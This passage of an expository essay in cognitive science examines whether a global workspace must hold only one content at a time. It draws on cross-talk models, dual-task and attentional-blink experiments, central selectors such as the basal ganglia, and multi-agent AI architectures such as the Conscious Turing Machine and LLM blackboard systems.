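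Modules in a brain don't have the same evidence, however. Suppose "ice cream" and "I scream" are equally likely before anyone speaks. The sound favours "ice cream" by 3 to 1, the grammar favours "I scream" by 4 to 1, and the fact that the family is at the dinner table favours "ice cream" by 2 to 1. A module that knows only the grammar will choose "I scream", and the other two will choose "ice cream", even though all three follow the same rule. If the three pieces of evidence are independent, the combined odds are

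$$3 \times \tfrac{1}{4} \times 2 = 1.5,$$

or 60 per cent in favour of "ice cream".

To reach that figure, the modules have to share their evidence, but they don't have to share a single winning interpretation. Each module could broadcast its odds, and every module could then multiply them and get the same answer. Hearsay-II's blackboard of rated hypotheses worked similarly. The differences in the modules' evidence are a good reason to have a shared store, but they don't by themselves explain why it should be small.

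The case for a single winner is stronger when each module handles a different part of the interpretation. Suppose three cooks know that exactly one of three guests is a vegetarian but have no idea which. Each guest has a two-thirds chance of eating meat, so if each cook plans for a different guest and chooses the likelier option, all three will cook meat and the vegetarian's meal will be wrong. This happens even though the cooks have the same information and don't disagree about any guest. To make their plans fit together, someone has to choose a complete combination, such as "the second guest is the vegetarian", and tell all three.

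Sharing the probability of every combination would also solve the problem, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Twenty ambiguous words with two readings each can be combined in more than a million ways. A single complete interpretation is much shorter to broadcast, and its parts fit together if the process that chose it considered them jointly. A brain that has to coordinate many modules quickly would have good reason to broadcast a single interpretation, though other methods can also produce agreement.

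### Consistent contents can be numerous

A workspace that must be consistent could still be large. Consistency restricts which contents can be in the workspace together without limiting their number, so a store could hold a thousand facts about a room as long as none contradicted another. In rivalry, for example, two views that fit together both contribute to what a person sees, and one excludes the other only when they conflict.

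The gap appears in Baars's own derivation of limited capacity from consistency. He writes that a consistent message has to exclude "irrelevant or contradictory messages", and infers that capacity is limited. Contradictory messages have to stay out, but an irrelevant one, such as a fuel light that comes on during a conversation about lunch, doesn't contradict anything. Elsewhere in the book, Baars leaves open whether more than one consistent message can enter the workspace in a single cycle, and says he assumes only one for simplicity. By 2013, Baars and colleagues were listing consistency and limited capacity as separate properties, though they also suggested that interference between broadcasts might explain the limit.

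Human performance suggests a limit that conflict alone can't explain, since the two targets in the attentional blink compete without contradicting each other.

A small capacity doesn't guarantee consistency either. A workspace with room for one content could broadcast "the road is clear" and, a moment later, "the road is blocked". If some modules were still using the first message when others began using the second, the modules would be working from contradictory information. A single content can also contain a contradiction. The devil's pitchfork is a drawing whose parts each look solid but don't join up into a possible object. Baars notes that people never experience it accurately as a whole, and what they see changes as their eyes move around it. A coherent drawing with more lines would cause no difficulty, so the limit on what they see comes from the figure's incoherence.

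Defenders of a small workspace can reply that related items group together into one content. Baars, for example, points out that each part of a stadium scene helps to predict the rest. Dehaene and Naccache make a similar argument about Claude, a language model. Researchers found about 25 concepts active at once in a part of Claude's internal activity that resembles a workspace. Dehaene and Naccache suggest that many of these concepts may be facets of one object or scene, and that the whole set may be better described as a single "state of mind".

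Grouping is a reasonable answer to the stadium example, but it needs a test of what counts as one content. If any set of compatible items qualifies, every consistent workspace holds exactly one content by definition, and no experiment could show otherwise. Baars's remark about prediction offers a stricter test. A spectator who sees the stands on one side of a stadium can predict much about the other side, so the two can belong to one content. A driver can't use the fuel light to predict what the passenger will ask, so by the same test the light and the question are two contents. They are also compatible, so the need for consistency is no reason to keep either out of the workspace.

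### What a single interpretation leaves out

Committing to one interpretation can also lead to bad decisions. Suppose a driver sees a shiny patch on the road at night that has a 60 per cent chance of being water and a 40 per cent chance of being ice. Slowing down means a loss of 1 unit in time and trouble, and crossing ice at full speed means a loss of 50. The expected loss from not slowing down is 0.4 × 50, or 20, so the driver should slow down, as they should whenever the chance of ice is above 2 per cent. But if the workspace broadcasts only "water", a module that plans the next few seconds receives no information that would lead it to brake.

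Repeated sampling can recover some of the lost information. If the workspace drew five independent samples, the probability of broadcasting "ice" at least once would be 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92 per cent. At five to ten broadcasts a second, this would take half a second to a second. But the method works badly for unlikely dangers. With a 3 per cent chance of ice, slowing down is still the better choice, yet five samples would include "ice" only 14 per cent of the time. A workspace that holds on to each interpretation to coordinate its modules will take even longer to reach the alternatives.

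Dehaene and colleagues describe another source of help, self-monitoring. When people perceive or decide something, they almost always estimate how likely they are to be right. If the workspace broadcast "water" with 60 per cent confidence, and the only alternative was ice, the planning module could infer a 40 per cent chance of ice. With a third possibility, such as a harmless strip of new tarmac, a single confidence figure isn't enough. The remaining 40 per cent could be nearly all ice or nearly all tarmac, and the driver should treat these cases differently.

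Confidence doesn't come automatically with a broadcast. Dehaene and colleagues treat the two as separate abilities, and cite experiments in which inactivating prefrontal cortex impaired judgements of confidence but not performance on the task itself. They also mention that the brain may go on gathering evidence after a decision, and detect an error when the new evidence points the other way. The losing interpretation could then return in time to correct a mistake, if the modules outside the workspace had kept it.

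The workspace could also broadcast uncertainty about which interpretation is right. "This is water" and "this is ice" contradict each other, but "this is probably water and may be ice" is consistent and gives the driver a reason to slow down. People don't seem able to see a Necker cube as probably in one orientation and possibly in the other, but they can easily think this way about a patch of road. A shared statement of uncertainty can therefore give the modules compatible information without selecting one interpretation.

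## Settling conflicts between modules

A driver can believe that a patch of road is probably water and possibly ice, but can't both take a motorway exit and drive past it. Suppose the driver is low on fuel, which is a reason to exit, and late for an appointment, which is a reason to stay on the motorway. If the driver steered by the average of the two plans, the car would hit the barrier between the roads.

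Tasks that use different parts of the body can also interfere with each other inside the brain. This interference, called cross-talk, happens when two processes use the same internal representations or pathways. When tasks compete for the body, the brain has to choose between actions, but it might do so only at the last step before the muscles. Cross-talk could limit what a person can think about even while sitting still.

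### Competition for the body

In 1987, Alan Allport and Odmar Neumann argued that attention's limited capacity is a result of selecting, not a shortage of some mental resource that forces people to select. Psychologists call this the selection-for-action view. To reach for one of five cups, a person has to guide their hand by that cup's position and not by the positions of the other four. The brain may have analysed all five perfectly well, but it still has to disconnect four of them from the control of the hand. Psychologists have often treated limited capacity as the reason people find it difficult to do two things at once, which is circular if that difficulty is the only evidence for the limit. *Imagine No Resources* (2026) continues the debate by presenting attention as selection for choice, against a long line of theories based on limited capacity.

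The need to choose between actions is a good reason for winner-take-all contests, since a hand that reaches halfway between two cups picks up neither. It is a weaker reason for a single contest covering the whole mind. Redgrave, Prescott and Gurney (1999) point out in *The basal ganglia* that most people can walk and chew gum at the same time, because a plan that gains control of one set of muscles doesn't normally stop other plans from controlling the rest.

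Thinking is also hard to do in parallel. A person has only one mouth, which limits how many questions they can answer aloud at once. But Feng, Schwemmer and colleagues (2014) note in *Multitasking versus multiplexing* that memory retrieval, mental imagery, planning and problem solving are just as limited, though none of them requires movement. In the attentional blink, people likewise miss the second target even when they can take their time reporting both after the stream ends. A supporter of selection for action could reply that thoughts prepare actions and inherit their limits. But people can make a remark and a hand movement at the same time, so the reply doesn't explain why preparing them should conflict.

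Ezequiel Morsella (2005) links consciousness to conflict over control of the body. The pupil adjusts to light without conscious involvement, and no other system competes to control it. By contrast, many systems use the skeletal muscles, which people can move voluntarily, for different purposes, such as getting air, avoiding injury and reaching a goal. Morsella argues that these systems need conscious states to influence voluntary action together, because otherwise each would act in isolation.

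When a swimmer stays underwater to pick up a coin, one module drives the chest muscles to inhale while another drives them to hold the breath, and they can't do both. The swimmer feels the urge to breathe the whole time, and only its effect on the muscles is blocked. In binocular rivalry, by contrast, the losing picture disappears from awareness. Conflict over action may therefore need a shared state in which competing urges can interact, but the example gives no reason to admit only one of them.

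### The Stroop task and cross-talk

In the Stroop task, people name the ink colour of a printed colour word. When the word and the ink conflict, as with GREEN printed in red, they are slower and make more mistakes than when the two match or when they read the word aloud. Reading is so practised that the word activates the response "green" even though the task is to name the ink.

A 1990 neural network by Jonathan Cohen, Kevin Dunbar and James McClelland reproduces this effect with two pathways that converge on the same verbal responses. The pathway from the written word has stronger connections than the pathway from the colour. If the word sends a signal of 2 to "green" and the colour sends a signal of 1 to "red", the network answers "green". A control unit for colour naming can strengthen the colour pathway until its signal reaches, say, 3, and the network then answers "red". But the word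 still sends its signal of 2 to "green", which slows the response.

Feng and colleagues extend the task to separate cross-talk from competition for the body. The person now has to name the colour aloud while pressing a button that depends on the word. Colour naming uses the voice and the word task uses the hand, so the body could do both. But to choose the right button, the brain has to activate its representation of the word, which also feeds the voice. Feng and colleagues think the combination is almost impossible, at least without a lot of practice.

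People can learn fairly easily to repeat speech they hear while copy-typing a written text, but they find it much harder to read a text aloud while typing from dictation. Both combinations use the ears, eyes, voice and hands. In the easier one, sound goes to speech and print goes to typing, along largely separate routes. In the harder one, the routes cross, so both tasks need the brain's representations of word sounds and spellings, but for different words.

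### Why brains share representations

Separate representations for every task would remove this interference. Musslick and Cohen (2021), in *Rationalizing constraints on the capacity for cognitive control*, argue that brains share representations between tasks because sharing makes learning faster. A person who can already read can quickly learn to press a button for each word, because they only have to connect their existing representation of the word to a hand movement. What they have learned about words in one task also helps in the next.

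We can see the drawback in a small network with three inputs (a colour, a written word and a tone) and three outputs (voice, hand and foot). Any input can control any output, so there are nine possible tasks. In the shared design, a separate group of internal units represents each input, and each group connects to all three outputs.

Suppose the network has to name the colour, press a button for the word and tap a pedal for the tone at the same time. All three groups have to be active, so each output receives the signal it needs and two that it doesn't. Even with two tasks, each output in use receives one unwanted signal, so the network can run only one task at a time without interference.

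In the separate design, each of the nine tasks has its own group of internal units. The network can activate the three groups it needs and leave the other six silent, so the three tasks run without interfering with each other. But it needs nine groups instead of the shared design's three, and it has to learn to recognise the colour three times, once for each output. With ten inputs and ten outputs, the shared design needs ten groups and the separate design needs a hundred.

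In the shared design, if only the colour group is active, it can control the voice, hand and foot together, because all three receive the same colour and nothing else. The network can therefore send one content everywhere, as a workspace with a capacity of one does, though it can't send three contents to three different places.

The same problem affects contents that don't belong to separate tasks. Musslick and Cohen give the example of a red car and a grey house. If the brain represents both colours with the same units, the activity for "red", "grey", "car" and "house" doesn't show which object is red. The brain can attend to one object at a time or learn a dedicated representation for a particular combination, as it seems to do for familiar faces.

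They also argue that the more general a representation is, the more tasks use it and the more conflict it can cause. A global workspace is an extreme case, since every module can read it. Cross-talk therefore explains why even compatible contents may have to compete for access, which the need for consistency doesn't explain. The fuel light and a passenger's question are compatible, but they may still interfere if the workspace represents both with the same neurons.

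A larger workspace could avoid this by giving each content its own set of neurons. Every module would then have to connect to each set, learn to read it, and identify which content was relevant to its own work. These requirements make a small workspace more efficient, but not unavoidable.

### How quickly cross-talk limits a large network

In a network with three inputs and three outputs, all pathways are shared. Brains share only some of their pathways and are much larger, so one might expect them to run many tasks at once. Feng and colleagues simulated networks with between 10 and 1,000 pathways, each able to perform a simple two-choice task. Each input also connected to a proportion of the other outputs, where it pushed towards the wrong answer 75 per cent of the time. Each pathway had its own control unit, and any number of these units could be active at once. A computer searched for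 the settings that gave the best overall performance.

When no pathways overlapped, the network could run all its tasks at once. With an overlap of 20 per cent, a network of 1,000 pathways performed best with fewer than 14 active. This result came from the more realistic of two models, in which evidence for each answer builds up until it reaches a threshold. In the simpler model, the best number was higher but still below 30, and making the network a hundred times larger only about tripled it. Running more than the best number reduced performance more than running fewer. The 20 per cent figure is plausible, since Feng and colleagues estimated overlaps of 15 and 23 per cent from two maps of connections in the macaque brain.

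A rough calculation explains why size matters so little. Suppose *K* pathways are active and each sends a signal of strength 1. A given output receives its own signal plus signals from about 20 per cent of the other *K* − 1 active pathways. Three quarters of those hurt and one quarter help, so the average support for the right answer is

$$1 - 0.2\,(K-1)\,(0.75-0.25) = 1 - 0.1\,(K-1)$$

This falls to zero when *K* is 11. The total number of pathways doesn't appear, because silent pathways cause no interference. A larger network can do somewhat better by using pathways that happen to overlap less, but the limit still applies.

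If every active pathway reaches every output, as in a workspace that all modules read, the fraction of outputs each pathway reaches rises from 0.2 to 1, and average support falls to zero at three active pathways. This result depends on how often signals disagree, which nobody has measured for the contents of a workspace, but three is of the right order for a store that holds one to four items.

Cross-talk alone doesn't usually set the limit at exactly one. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their models allow more tasks than people can manage. They suggest that real brains have more sources of interference, including several stages of processing and feedback between them. The limit they model is also on the number of tasks that need control, not the number of conscious contents.

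### The delay to a second task

Psychologists measure conflict between tasks by asking people to respond to two stimuli in quick succession. People respond more slowly to the second stimulus when it comes soon after the first, a delay known as the psychological refractory period. Pashler (1994) concluded from such experiments that a "stubborn bottleneck" affects the choice of actions and probably memory retrieval. This would place the bottleneck between perception and movement.

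Marti, Sigman and Dehaene (2012), in *A shared cortical bottleneck underlying Attentional Blink and Psychological Refractory Period*, tested this with a tone and a letter. People pressed one of two buttons to report whether the tone was high or low, then one of two others to report whether a Y or a Z had appeared in a rapid stream of letters. The Y or Z came 100, 200, 400 or 900 milliseconds after the tone.

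The bottleneck theory makes a precise prediction. Suppose the brain can perceive the letter while it deals with the tone, but can't choose a response to it until time *T*, when it has chosen a response to the tone. If the letter appears *s* milliseconds after the tone, and perceiving it, choosing a response and moving the finger take *p*, *c* and *m* milliseconds, the response time for the letter is

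$$RT_2 = \max(T,\; s+p) + c + m - s$$

If *T* = 400, *p* = 100, *c* = 150 and *m* = 100, the response times at the four intervals are 550, 450, 350 and 350 milliseconds. Between the two shortest intervals, showing the letter 100 milliseconds earlier makes it wait 100 milliseconds longer, so the slope is −1. The next two slopes are −0.5 and 0.

The measured slopes were −1.03, −0.40 and −0.13. At the shortest interval, people who had just responded slowly to the tone also tended to respond slowly to the letter, with an average correlation of 0.62. At the longest interval, the correlation was only 0.18.

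Recordings from ten of the participants showed which stage of processing was delayed. The early brain activity that distinguished the target letter from the other letters came at its normal times, about 270 and 350 milliseconds after the letter appeared. Later activity, which normally came at about 430 and 550 milliseconds and included much of the frontal cortex, was delayed when the interval was short. When people missed the letter, the early activity still occurred but the late activity was much weaker. Marti and colleagues conclude that the delay and the attentional blink have the same cause. While the tone occupies the workspace, the letter is held in a sensory store, and if it fades before the workspace is free, the person never sees it.

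This links conflict between tasks to the workspace more closely than the simulations do. Marti and colleagues also cite evidence that a first target can disrupt perception of a second even when people only have to notice it, without responding, so competition between responses can't be the whole explanation in that case.

### Whether practice removes the queue

David Meyer and David Kieras argue that the queue is a strategy. In their models, people who have learned two tasks well can choose both responses at once, but may hold one back because the instructions put the other first or because they prefer caution. In *Virtually Perfect Time Sharing in Dual-Task Performance* (2001), Schumacher, Seymour and colleagues, including Meyer and Kieras, looked for people who could do two tasks without queuing.

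Eight students said "one", "two" or "three" in response to low, medium or high tones, and pressed one of three keys to show the position of a circle on a screen. The researchers told them to give the tasks equal priority, let them respond in either order and paid them for speed. In the first session that combined the tasks, doing both slowed the spoken response by 121 milliseconds and the key press by 46, compared with blocks of only one task. Three sessions later, the delays were 11 and 4 milliseconds, too small to distinguish from zero. By then the students had performed each task about 2,000 times.

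The researchers then told the same students to respond to the tone first, and presented the circle 50 to 1,000 milliseconds after the tone. The familiar delay in responding returned when the interval was short. The students hadn't lost their skill, so the instructions must account for at least part of the delay.

Defenders of a bottleneck have another explanation for the good results, which is that the students may have made the two choices at different times. The key presses took about 280 milliseconds and the spoken responses about 450, so a student could have chosen the key between 100 and 150 milliseconds and only begun choosing a word at 200. A bottleneck would then cause no delay. Schumacher and colleagues therefore tested eleven other students on a harder key task, which took about as long as the spoken one. After practice, doing both tasks together slowed responses on the two tasks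 by an average of 96 and 56 milliseconds, much more than before. But some students still had almost no slowdown while others had a large one, which the researchers attribute to differences in how cautiously people schedule their tasks.

*Virtually no evidence for virtually perfect time-sharing* (2004) disputed the original result with two experiments that reduced possible confounds and found significant interference. In a study by Torsten Schubert and colleagues, reported by Carrier Management (2026), people who practised two tasks for up to 12 days became faster and more accurate, but the underlying processes still didn't run completely in parallel. Marti and colleagues cite an earlier study of over 10,000 trials, which found that practice shortened the central stage, but two tasks still couldn't use it at the same time.

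Marti and colleagues also use their own recordings to argue against Meyer and Kieras. If people chose both responses in parallel and merely held the second one back, the brain activity linked to seeing the letter should have come on time. Instead it came late, without lasting any longer. However, participants were told to respond to the tone first, and that instruction brought the delay back in Schumacher and colleagues' students. The recordings are therefore better evidence of which processing is delayed than of whether the delay is unavoidable. The missed letters are harder to explain as a strategy, because people trying to respond to a letter have no reason to miss it deliberately.

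Musslick and Cohen explain much of this evidence by proposing that two tasks interfere at first because they share representations, which practice gradually separates. They cite a brain-imaging study in which people whose task representations became more separate also improved more at doing both tasks together. Baars's theory leads to a similar expectation, since routine tasks can bypass the workspace. So even if practice can remove the delay, new tasks could still depend on a workspace with a capacity of one. But defenders of this view need a way to tell when a task has left the workspace without relying on the delay disappearing, because otherwise no result could count against them.

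### Whether conflict needs a central arbiter

The two-unit circuit, in which each candidate inhibits the other, can settle a conflict without a central selector, but the number of connections grows quickly as candidates are added. If each of *n* candidates inhibits all the others, the network needs *n*(*n* − 1) connections. If each one connects only to a central selector, with one connection in each direction, the network needs 2*n*. For 50 candidates, the totals are 2,450 and 100. Another candidate adds 100 connections to the first network and two to the second.

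Redgrave and colleagues use this comparison to argue that vertebrates evolved a central selector, the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain. Each competing module sends the selector a signal of how urgent its action is, on a common scale that makes feeding comparable with escape. The selector releases the winner and holds back the others. Redgrave and colleagues want selection to be winner-take-all so that a slight advantage produces a quick decision and losing plans don't distort the winner's movements. They also want some persistence, because an animal that switched between eating and drinking after every mouthful would do neither well.

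A central selector saves fewer connections if only some rivals conflict. Suppose the 50 rivals form ten groups of five, and each group competes for a different set of muscles. Mutual inhibition within the groups needs 10 × 5 × 4 = 200 connections, only twice the 100 that a central selector needs. Redgrave and colleagues accept that many parts of the brain probably settle their own contests this way, but add that some higher level has to prevent bad combinations, such as walking forwards while looking backwards. A central selector is most useful when a brain can't predict which plans will conflict, as happens whenever someone learns a new task.

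Even so, a central selector isn't a global workspace. It needs a signal of how strongly the fuel module supports taking the exit, but not the information that the tank is nearly empty, and it doesn't have to send anything to the memory or language modules. Redgrave and colleagues propose that the basal ganglia settle conflicts over "limited motor and cognitive resources", so on their account the same structures might also choose between trains of thought, and could do so without broadcasting the winner's content.

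Managing cross-talk doesn't require a single arbiter either. In Feng and colleagues' networks, each task has its own control unit, and the limit comes from the pathways those units control. Some process has to find a good combination of settings, but that process could be learning spread across the network. Musslick and Cohen describe control in such networks as distributed, with no dedicated centre.

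A selector can only choose between taking the exit and keeping the appointment, but broadcasting the content can remove the conflict. If the driver remembers that there is a filling station beside the meeting place, and the planning and navigation modules both receive that fact, the driver can refuel there and still keep the appointment. This is a good reason to have a global workspace, but a large workspace could also deliver that fact.

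## Coordinating the whole system one step at a time

The driver who was low on fuel and late for an appointment resolved the conflict by remembering a filling station beside the meeting place. Several modules had to work in a particular order to do this. Vision registered the fuel light, memory supplied the filling station, navigation checked that it was on the way, and planning dropped the next exit from the route. The driver may never have used these modules in that order before, and nobody is born with a connection between fuel lights and meeting places.

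Theorists give a third reason for a small workspace: it lets modules work in sequence on a task they were never wired together to do. If all the modules receive the same content, each can process it and possibly add something, and the best contribution becomes the content for the next step.

### One broadcast at a time

In *AI Consciousness is Inevitable* (2024), Blum and Blum describe how their Conscious Turing Machine would respond when someone sees a woman they know at a party but can't remember her name. One module submits the question "What's her name?" as urgent. The question wins the tournament, the machine broadcasts it, and many modules search for an answer at the same time. One finds that the two people met in a neuroscience class. The machine broadcasts this too, which leads another module to the woman's interest in consciousness. A third module suggests that her name begins with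 S, which is wrong, and a fourth suggests that it more likely begins with T. An hour after the party, a module that has received all these messages submits "Tina" with great certainty.

At each step, the modules search in parallel, a contest selects one result, the workspace broadcasts it, and any module that can use it responds with a new candidate. This process led from the neuroscience class to the letter T without a planned route, and without any module needing a record of which others could help.

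The next broadcast doesn't have to be a reply to the last one. The machine has 2²⁴ modules, or about 17 million, so a tournament takes 24 rounds. If a round lasts a tenth of a second and a new tournament starts in every round, the machine makes ten broadcasts a second. A reply takes 2.5 seconds, because the question needs one round to reach the modules and the reply needs 24 more to get through the tournament. In the meantime, the machine broadcasts the winners of 24 other tournaments. Blum and Blum point out that contests between eight candidates instead of two would shorten the tournament from 2.4 seconds to 0.8.

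Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *CTM-AI*, built a working system on this plan, with language models, image and sound models and external tools as its modules. In each round, every module produces a short finding, some questions for the others and a score for its own finding. The system picks one finding at random, favouring high scores. If its score is above a threshold, the system gives that finding as the answer; otherwise it broadcasts the finding and starts another round. The system identified sarcasm correctly in 72 per cent of cases on a standard test, more than the other multi-agent systems in the comparison. But its modules also question one another directly after a broadcast, so we can't tell from this result how much the one-item workspace contributed.

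### Finding what is relevant

Shanahan and Baars (2005), in *Applying global workspace theory to the frame problem*, argue that this cycle helps with the frame problem. The problem arose in artificial intelligence in 1969, when John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes asked how a program that reasons in formal logic could represent the effects of an action without also listing everything the action leaves unchanged. Painting a chair changes its colour but not its location, and such a program has to be told both. Logicians had largely solved this by the end of the 1990s. Philosophers, notably Jerry Fodor, took up the wider question of how a mind finds the few things it knows that are relevant to a situation when almost anything might be.

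Daniel Dennett illustrated the problem with three robots, each of which has to fetch an object from a room where a bomb is about to explode. The object and the bomb are on the same wagon. The first robot pulls the wagon out without working out that the bomb will come too. The second tries to work out every consequence of its plan. It has proved that the walls won't change colour and is starting a proof about how often the wheels will turn when the bomb goes off. The third is programmed to ignore irrelevant consequences, but runs out of time while listing them.

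Shanahan and Baars reply that a large store of knowledge isn't necessarily hard to search. A computer can find one item among a billion in a sorted tree with about 30 comparisons. Brains don't have sorted trees, but they have many modules that work in parallel. When a person looks at an inkblot, a module that constantly checks for elephant shapes can respond if the blot resembles one, so the person doesn't need to consider a face, then a butterfly, then an elephant.

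In Dennett's room, the workspace could broadcast the plan "pull the wagon out". A module that tracks which objects rest on others could output the prediction that the bomb will come too, while a module for wall colours would output nothing. No central process would have to go through the irrelevant facts.

Shanahan and Baars find support in computer models of analogy, where a person uses a remembered case to understand a new one. One of these models, MAC/FAC, can compare the new case with every remembered case in parallel, so with enough hardware a larger memory doesn't slow the search. They concede that other parallel designs would suit this model as well as a workspace would.

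They put more weight on a model called LISA, which activates one statement about the new case at a time. All the remembered cases respond in parallel, and LISA then works out the analogy step by step. Unlike some earlier models, it doesn't hold far more possible matches in working memory than people can, and like people, it is sensitive to the order in which it receives the parts of a problem. This is evidence that human analogy combines parallel search with serial steps, but it doesn't explain why a designer without human limits would choose that combination.

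Broadcasting also leaves part of the frame problem unsolved, because each module still has to detect what is relevant. This is easy for an elephant detector, because the shape is in the blot. It is harder when someone sees clouds and wonders whether to take an umbrella. A module that stores the fact that this afternoon's party has moved indoors has nothing to connect that fact to "clouds". It can contribute the fact only after another module's "I'm going to a party" wins a place in the workspace. The modules also have to rate their contributions on a comparable scale. In the Conscious Turing Machine, a learning rule lowers the ratings of modules that turn out to be wrong, like the one that suggested S.

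### The cost of reading

Broadcasting has a price, since every module has to read every message. With *M* modules and *k* contents in the workspace, each cycle takes

$$\text{readings} = M \times k$$

If 20 modules each read the same single content in the workspace, there are 20 readings per cycle. If all 20 put a result there and each module reads every result, there are 400. Suppose a module reads one content at a time and takes 10 milliseconds to read each. It needs 10 milliseconds per cycle in the first case and 200 in the second, which is the longest time that Baars and colleagues allow for a whole broadcast.

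A small workspace saves effort only on results that it never broadcasts, perhaps because an early winner solves the problem. If it broadcasts the same twenty results one after another, the modules still make 400 readings, spread over twenty cycles. This is a good reason to select before broadcasting, but it doesn't require a capacity of one, since a workspace that admitted the best three results would need only 60 readings per cycle.

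Modules can also avoid reading everything in full. MAC/FAC first uses a crude, quick comparison to reject most remembered cases, then compares only the rest in detail. If a quick check takes a twentieth as much computation as a full reading and lets through one content in ten, twenty modules checking twenty contents each would make 400 checks, equivalent to 20 full readings. They would then read the 40 contents that pass in full. The total is equivalent to 60 full readings, the same as for a workspace with three contents and no filter. Hearsay-II saved effort in a similar way by running its programs only when their conditions were met.

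The number of checks grows faster if modules have to check combinations of contents. Twenty contents form 190 pairs, so twenty modules would make 3,800 checks in total, compared with 60 for three contents. Broadcasting a single content leaves no pairs to check, but modules that need to combine facts then have to compare each new broadcast with stored earlier ones.

### Steps that depend on one another

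Modules can search at the same time, but some operations have to wait for others. To work out 12 × 3 + 4, a person has to multiply before adding. An adding module that started too soon might add 4 to 12 and get 16. If the workspace broadcasts 36 after the multiplication, the adding module can start from the right number.

Nakanishi, Baba and colleagues (2025) argue in *Hypothesis on the Functional Advantages of the Selection-Broadcast Cycle Structure* that a selection-broadcast cycle can run the same modules in any order, whereas a fixed pipeline would need a large tree of modules to do the same. Ten modules can be run in 10,000 different four-step sequences. A tree with a separate copy of a module at every branch would need 11,110 copies (10 + 100 + 1,000 + 10,000), while the cycle needs only the original ten modules. With this cycle, a robot that keeps bumping into people while following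 the shortest route could start using its person-detecting module without anyone rebuilding the robot.

Nakanishi and colleagues add that a memory module could record the sequence of broadcasts. If A had once led to B and then C, the module could supply C as soon as A came up again, reducing three cycles to two. They offer all this as a hypothesis, without experiments. The gain in efficiency comes from reusing modules and doesn't require a workspace, since an ordinary program can also call ten routines in any order without broadcasting anything.

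Reusing modules creates a problem, because the same sound may have to control the hand in one task and the voice in the next. *The Brain's Router* (Zylberberg, Fernández Slezak and colleagues, 2010) simulates a solution with about 21,000 spiking neurons and 46 million connections. Two sensory pathways lead to a router, in which different groups of neurons link particular stimuli to particular responses. A group triggers its response only if it receives both sensory evidence and a signal from task-setting neurons, which represent the instructions. The task-setting neurons for different tasks inhibit each other, so the router works on one task at a time. After the network responds, feedback switches off that task and the next can begin.

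When two stimuli came close together, the network was slow to respond to the second, as people are. Making the second stimulus harder to perceive did not add to the delay at short intervals, because the sensory neurons could do the extra processing while the router was busy. The response time increased at every interval when the second decision was made harder.

Zylberberg and colleagues then followed the second stimulus with a mask, a burst of competing input that made the stimulus's sensory trace fade faster. The network often failed to respond to the second stimulus at all, as people do in the attentional blink. It responded correctly on 49 per cent of trials when the two stimuli were 50 milliseconds apart, and on 90 per cent when they were 500 milliseconds apart.

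They also made the first stimulus in the router model 10 per cent stronger, which raised correct responses to the second from 49 to 76 per cent because the network dealt with the first one sooner. If the two targets simply suppressed each other, a stronger first target should have made the second harder to see. In experiments, people also show a weaker blink when the first target is easier to process. But people often see a second target that follows the first almost immediately, and the model doesn't reproduce this.

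The modellers built in the inhibition that makes the router serial, so its serial behaviour needs a separate justification. They say strict exclusion is necessary only when tasks require conflicting links, and the two simulated tasks didn't require them. They suggest brains may use strict exclusion everywhere, either as a precaution or because links share neurons.

Shared neurons would cause the same confusion as with the red car and the grey house, since two links active together could produce the same activity as a different pair of links. The router can avoid this by activating only one link at a time while sensory neurons hold the second stimulus. Zylberberg and colleagues leave chains of several tasks for future work, so their model supports the argument about chaining only indirectly.

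ACT-R, a computer architecture for simulating human thought, runs long chains of operations. *An Integrated Theory of the Mind* (Anderson, Bothell and colleagues, 2004) describes its separate modules for vision, memory, goals and control of the hands. Each module has one or more buffers that hold a single item each. A central system compares the buffers with a set of if–then rules, such as "if the goal is to add 4 and memory has supplied 36, look up their sum". Many rules may match, but only one can run in each cycle of about 50 milliseconds. That rule changes the buffers, and the next cycle begins. When people do two tasks at once, the delay is roughly 300 milliseconds. Zylberberg and colleagues reconcile the two figures by treating one routing operation as a series of such rules, which would be about six at 50 milliseconds each.

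ACT-R applies one rule at a time, but its capacity is not limited to one item, because a single rule can read the current goal, a remembered fact and a visible object together. It also does not broadcast. Each rule sends its request to a particular module, such as a request for the vision module to identify the object at a certain location. *Serial Modules in Parallel* (Byrne and Anderson, 2001) describes a version in which every module is serial but runs at the same time as the others. This version can reproduce the nearly perfect dual-task performance that Schumacher and colleagues found in students, because the two tasks need the central system at different moments.

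Serial control is a design choice, even among architectures of this kind. Anderson and colleagues note that three well-known alternatives to ACT-R, including Meyer and Kieras's EPIC, differ from it on this point, at least superficially.

### Coordination in computers

An online shop can process thousands of orders at once without sending a message to every program. When a customer buys a book, the ordering program sends the card details to the payment program's address. It then puts the order in a queue, where the order waits until the warehouse program is free. If two customers want the last copy, a lock lets only one program at a time change the stock count. The steps of each order happen in the right sequence, and most orders don't have to wait for one another. Brains may use similar methods. Graham (2014), in *Routing in the brain*, pointed out that researchers had barely studied how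 brains direct signals through their networks.

A defender of the workspace can reply that the shop's programmers knew in advance which program handled payments. In a new situation, the sending module may have no information about which module can help. Connecting every module to every other wouldn't solve this. Blum and Blum calculate that their machine would need 2⁴⁸ links, or about 280 trillion, and a module with 17 million inputs might need its own tournament to select which to read. Their machine instead starts with no links and connects two modules when they win successive broadcasts, so that they can then communicate directly. Someone learning to ride a bicycle would rely on the workspace at first and on direct links later.

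Computers do something similar on a local network. When a computer has another device's network address but not the hardware address needed for delivery, it broadcasts a request to every device. The device with that network address replies, and the computer stores the hardware address and sends later messages directly. Several computers can broadcast requests within the same fraction of a second, so the method needs broadcasting but doesn't need the whole network to share one content at a time.

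Salemi, Parmar and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods in *LLM-Based Multi-Agent Blackboard System for Information Discovery in Data Science*. A main agent, run by a language model, had to answer questions using data scattered across many files. Helper agents each looked after a group of files, and another could search the web. In one version, the main agent assigned tasks to specific helpers. In the other, it posted a request on a blackboard, and each helper decided whether it could contribute.

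With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the language model, the blackboard version scored an average of 28.5 per cent on three sets of problems, against 24.0 per cent for the version with named helpers. It also had the higher average with the three other language models, though not in every subject. On astronomy questions, which drew on 1,556 files, it scored 18.0 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Pro, against 8.5 per cent for the version with named helpers. Salemi and colleagues attribute the advantage to a main agent's inability to know exactly what each helper has. The blackboard version cost about 1.8 times as much per question because every helper reads each request.

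This is good evidence for sending out requests that aren't addressed to a particular helper when expertise is hard to predict, but not for a capacity of one. Several helpers could reply to the same request, and the main agent read all their replies. In one case, three of the eight helpers responded, and the answer needed files from different groups.

### Whether coordination needs a single content

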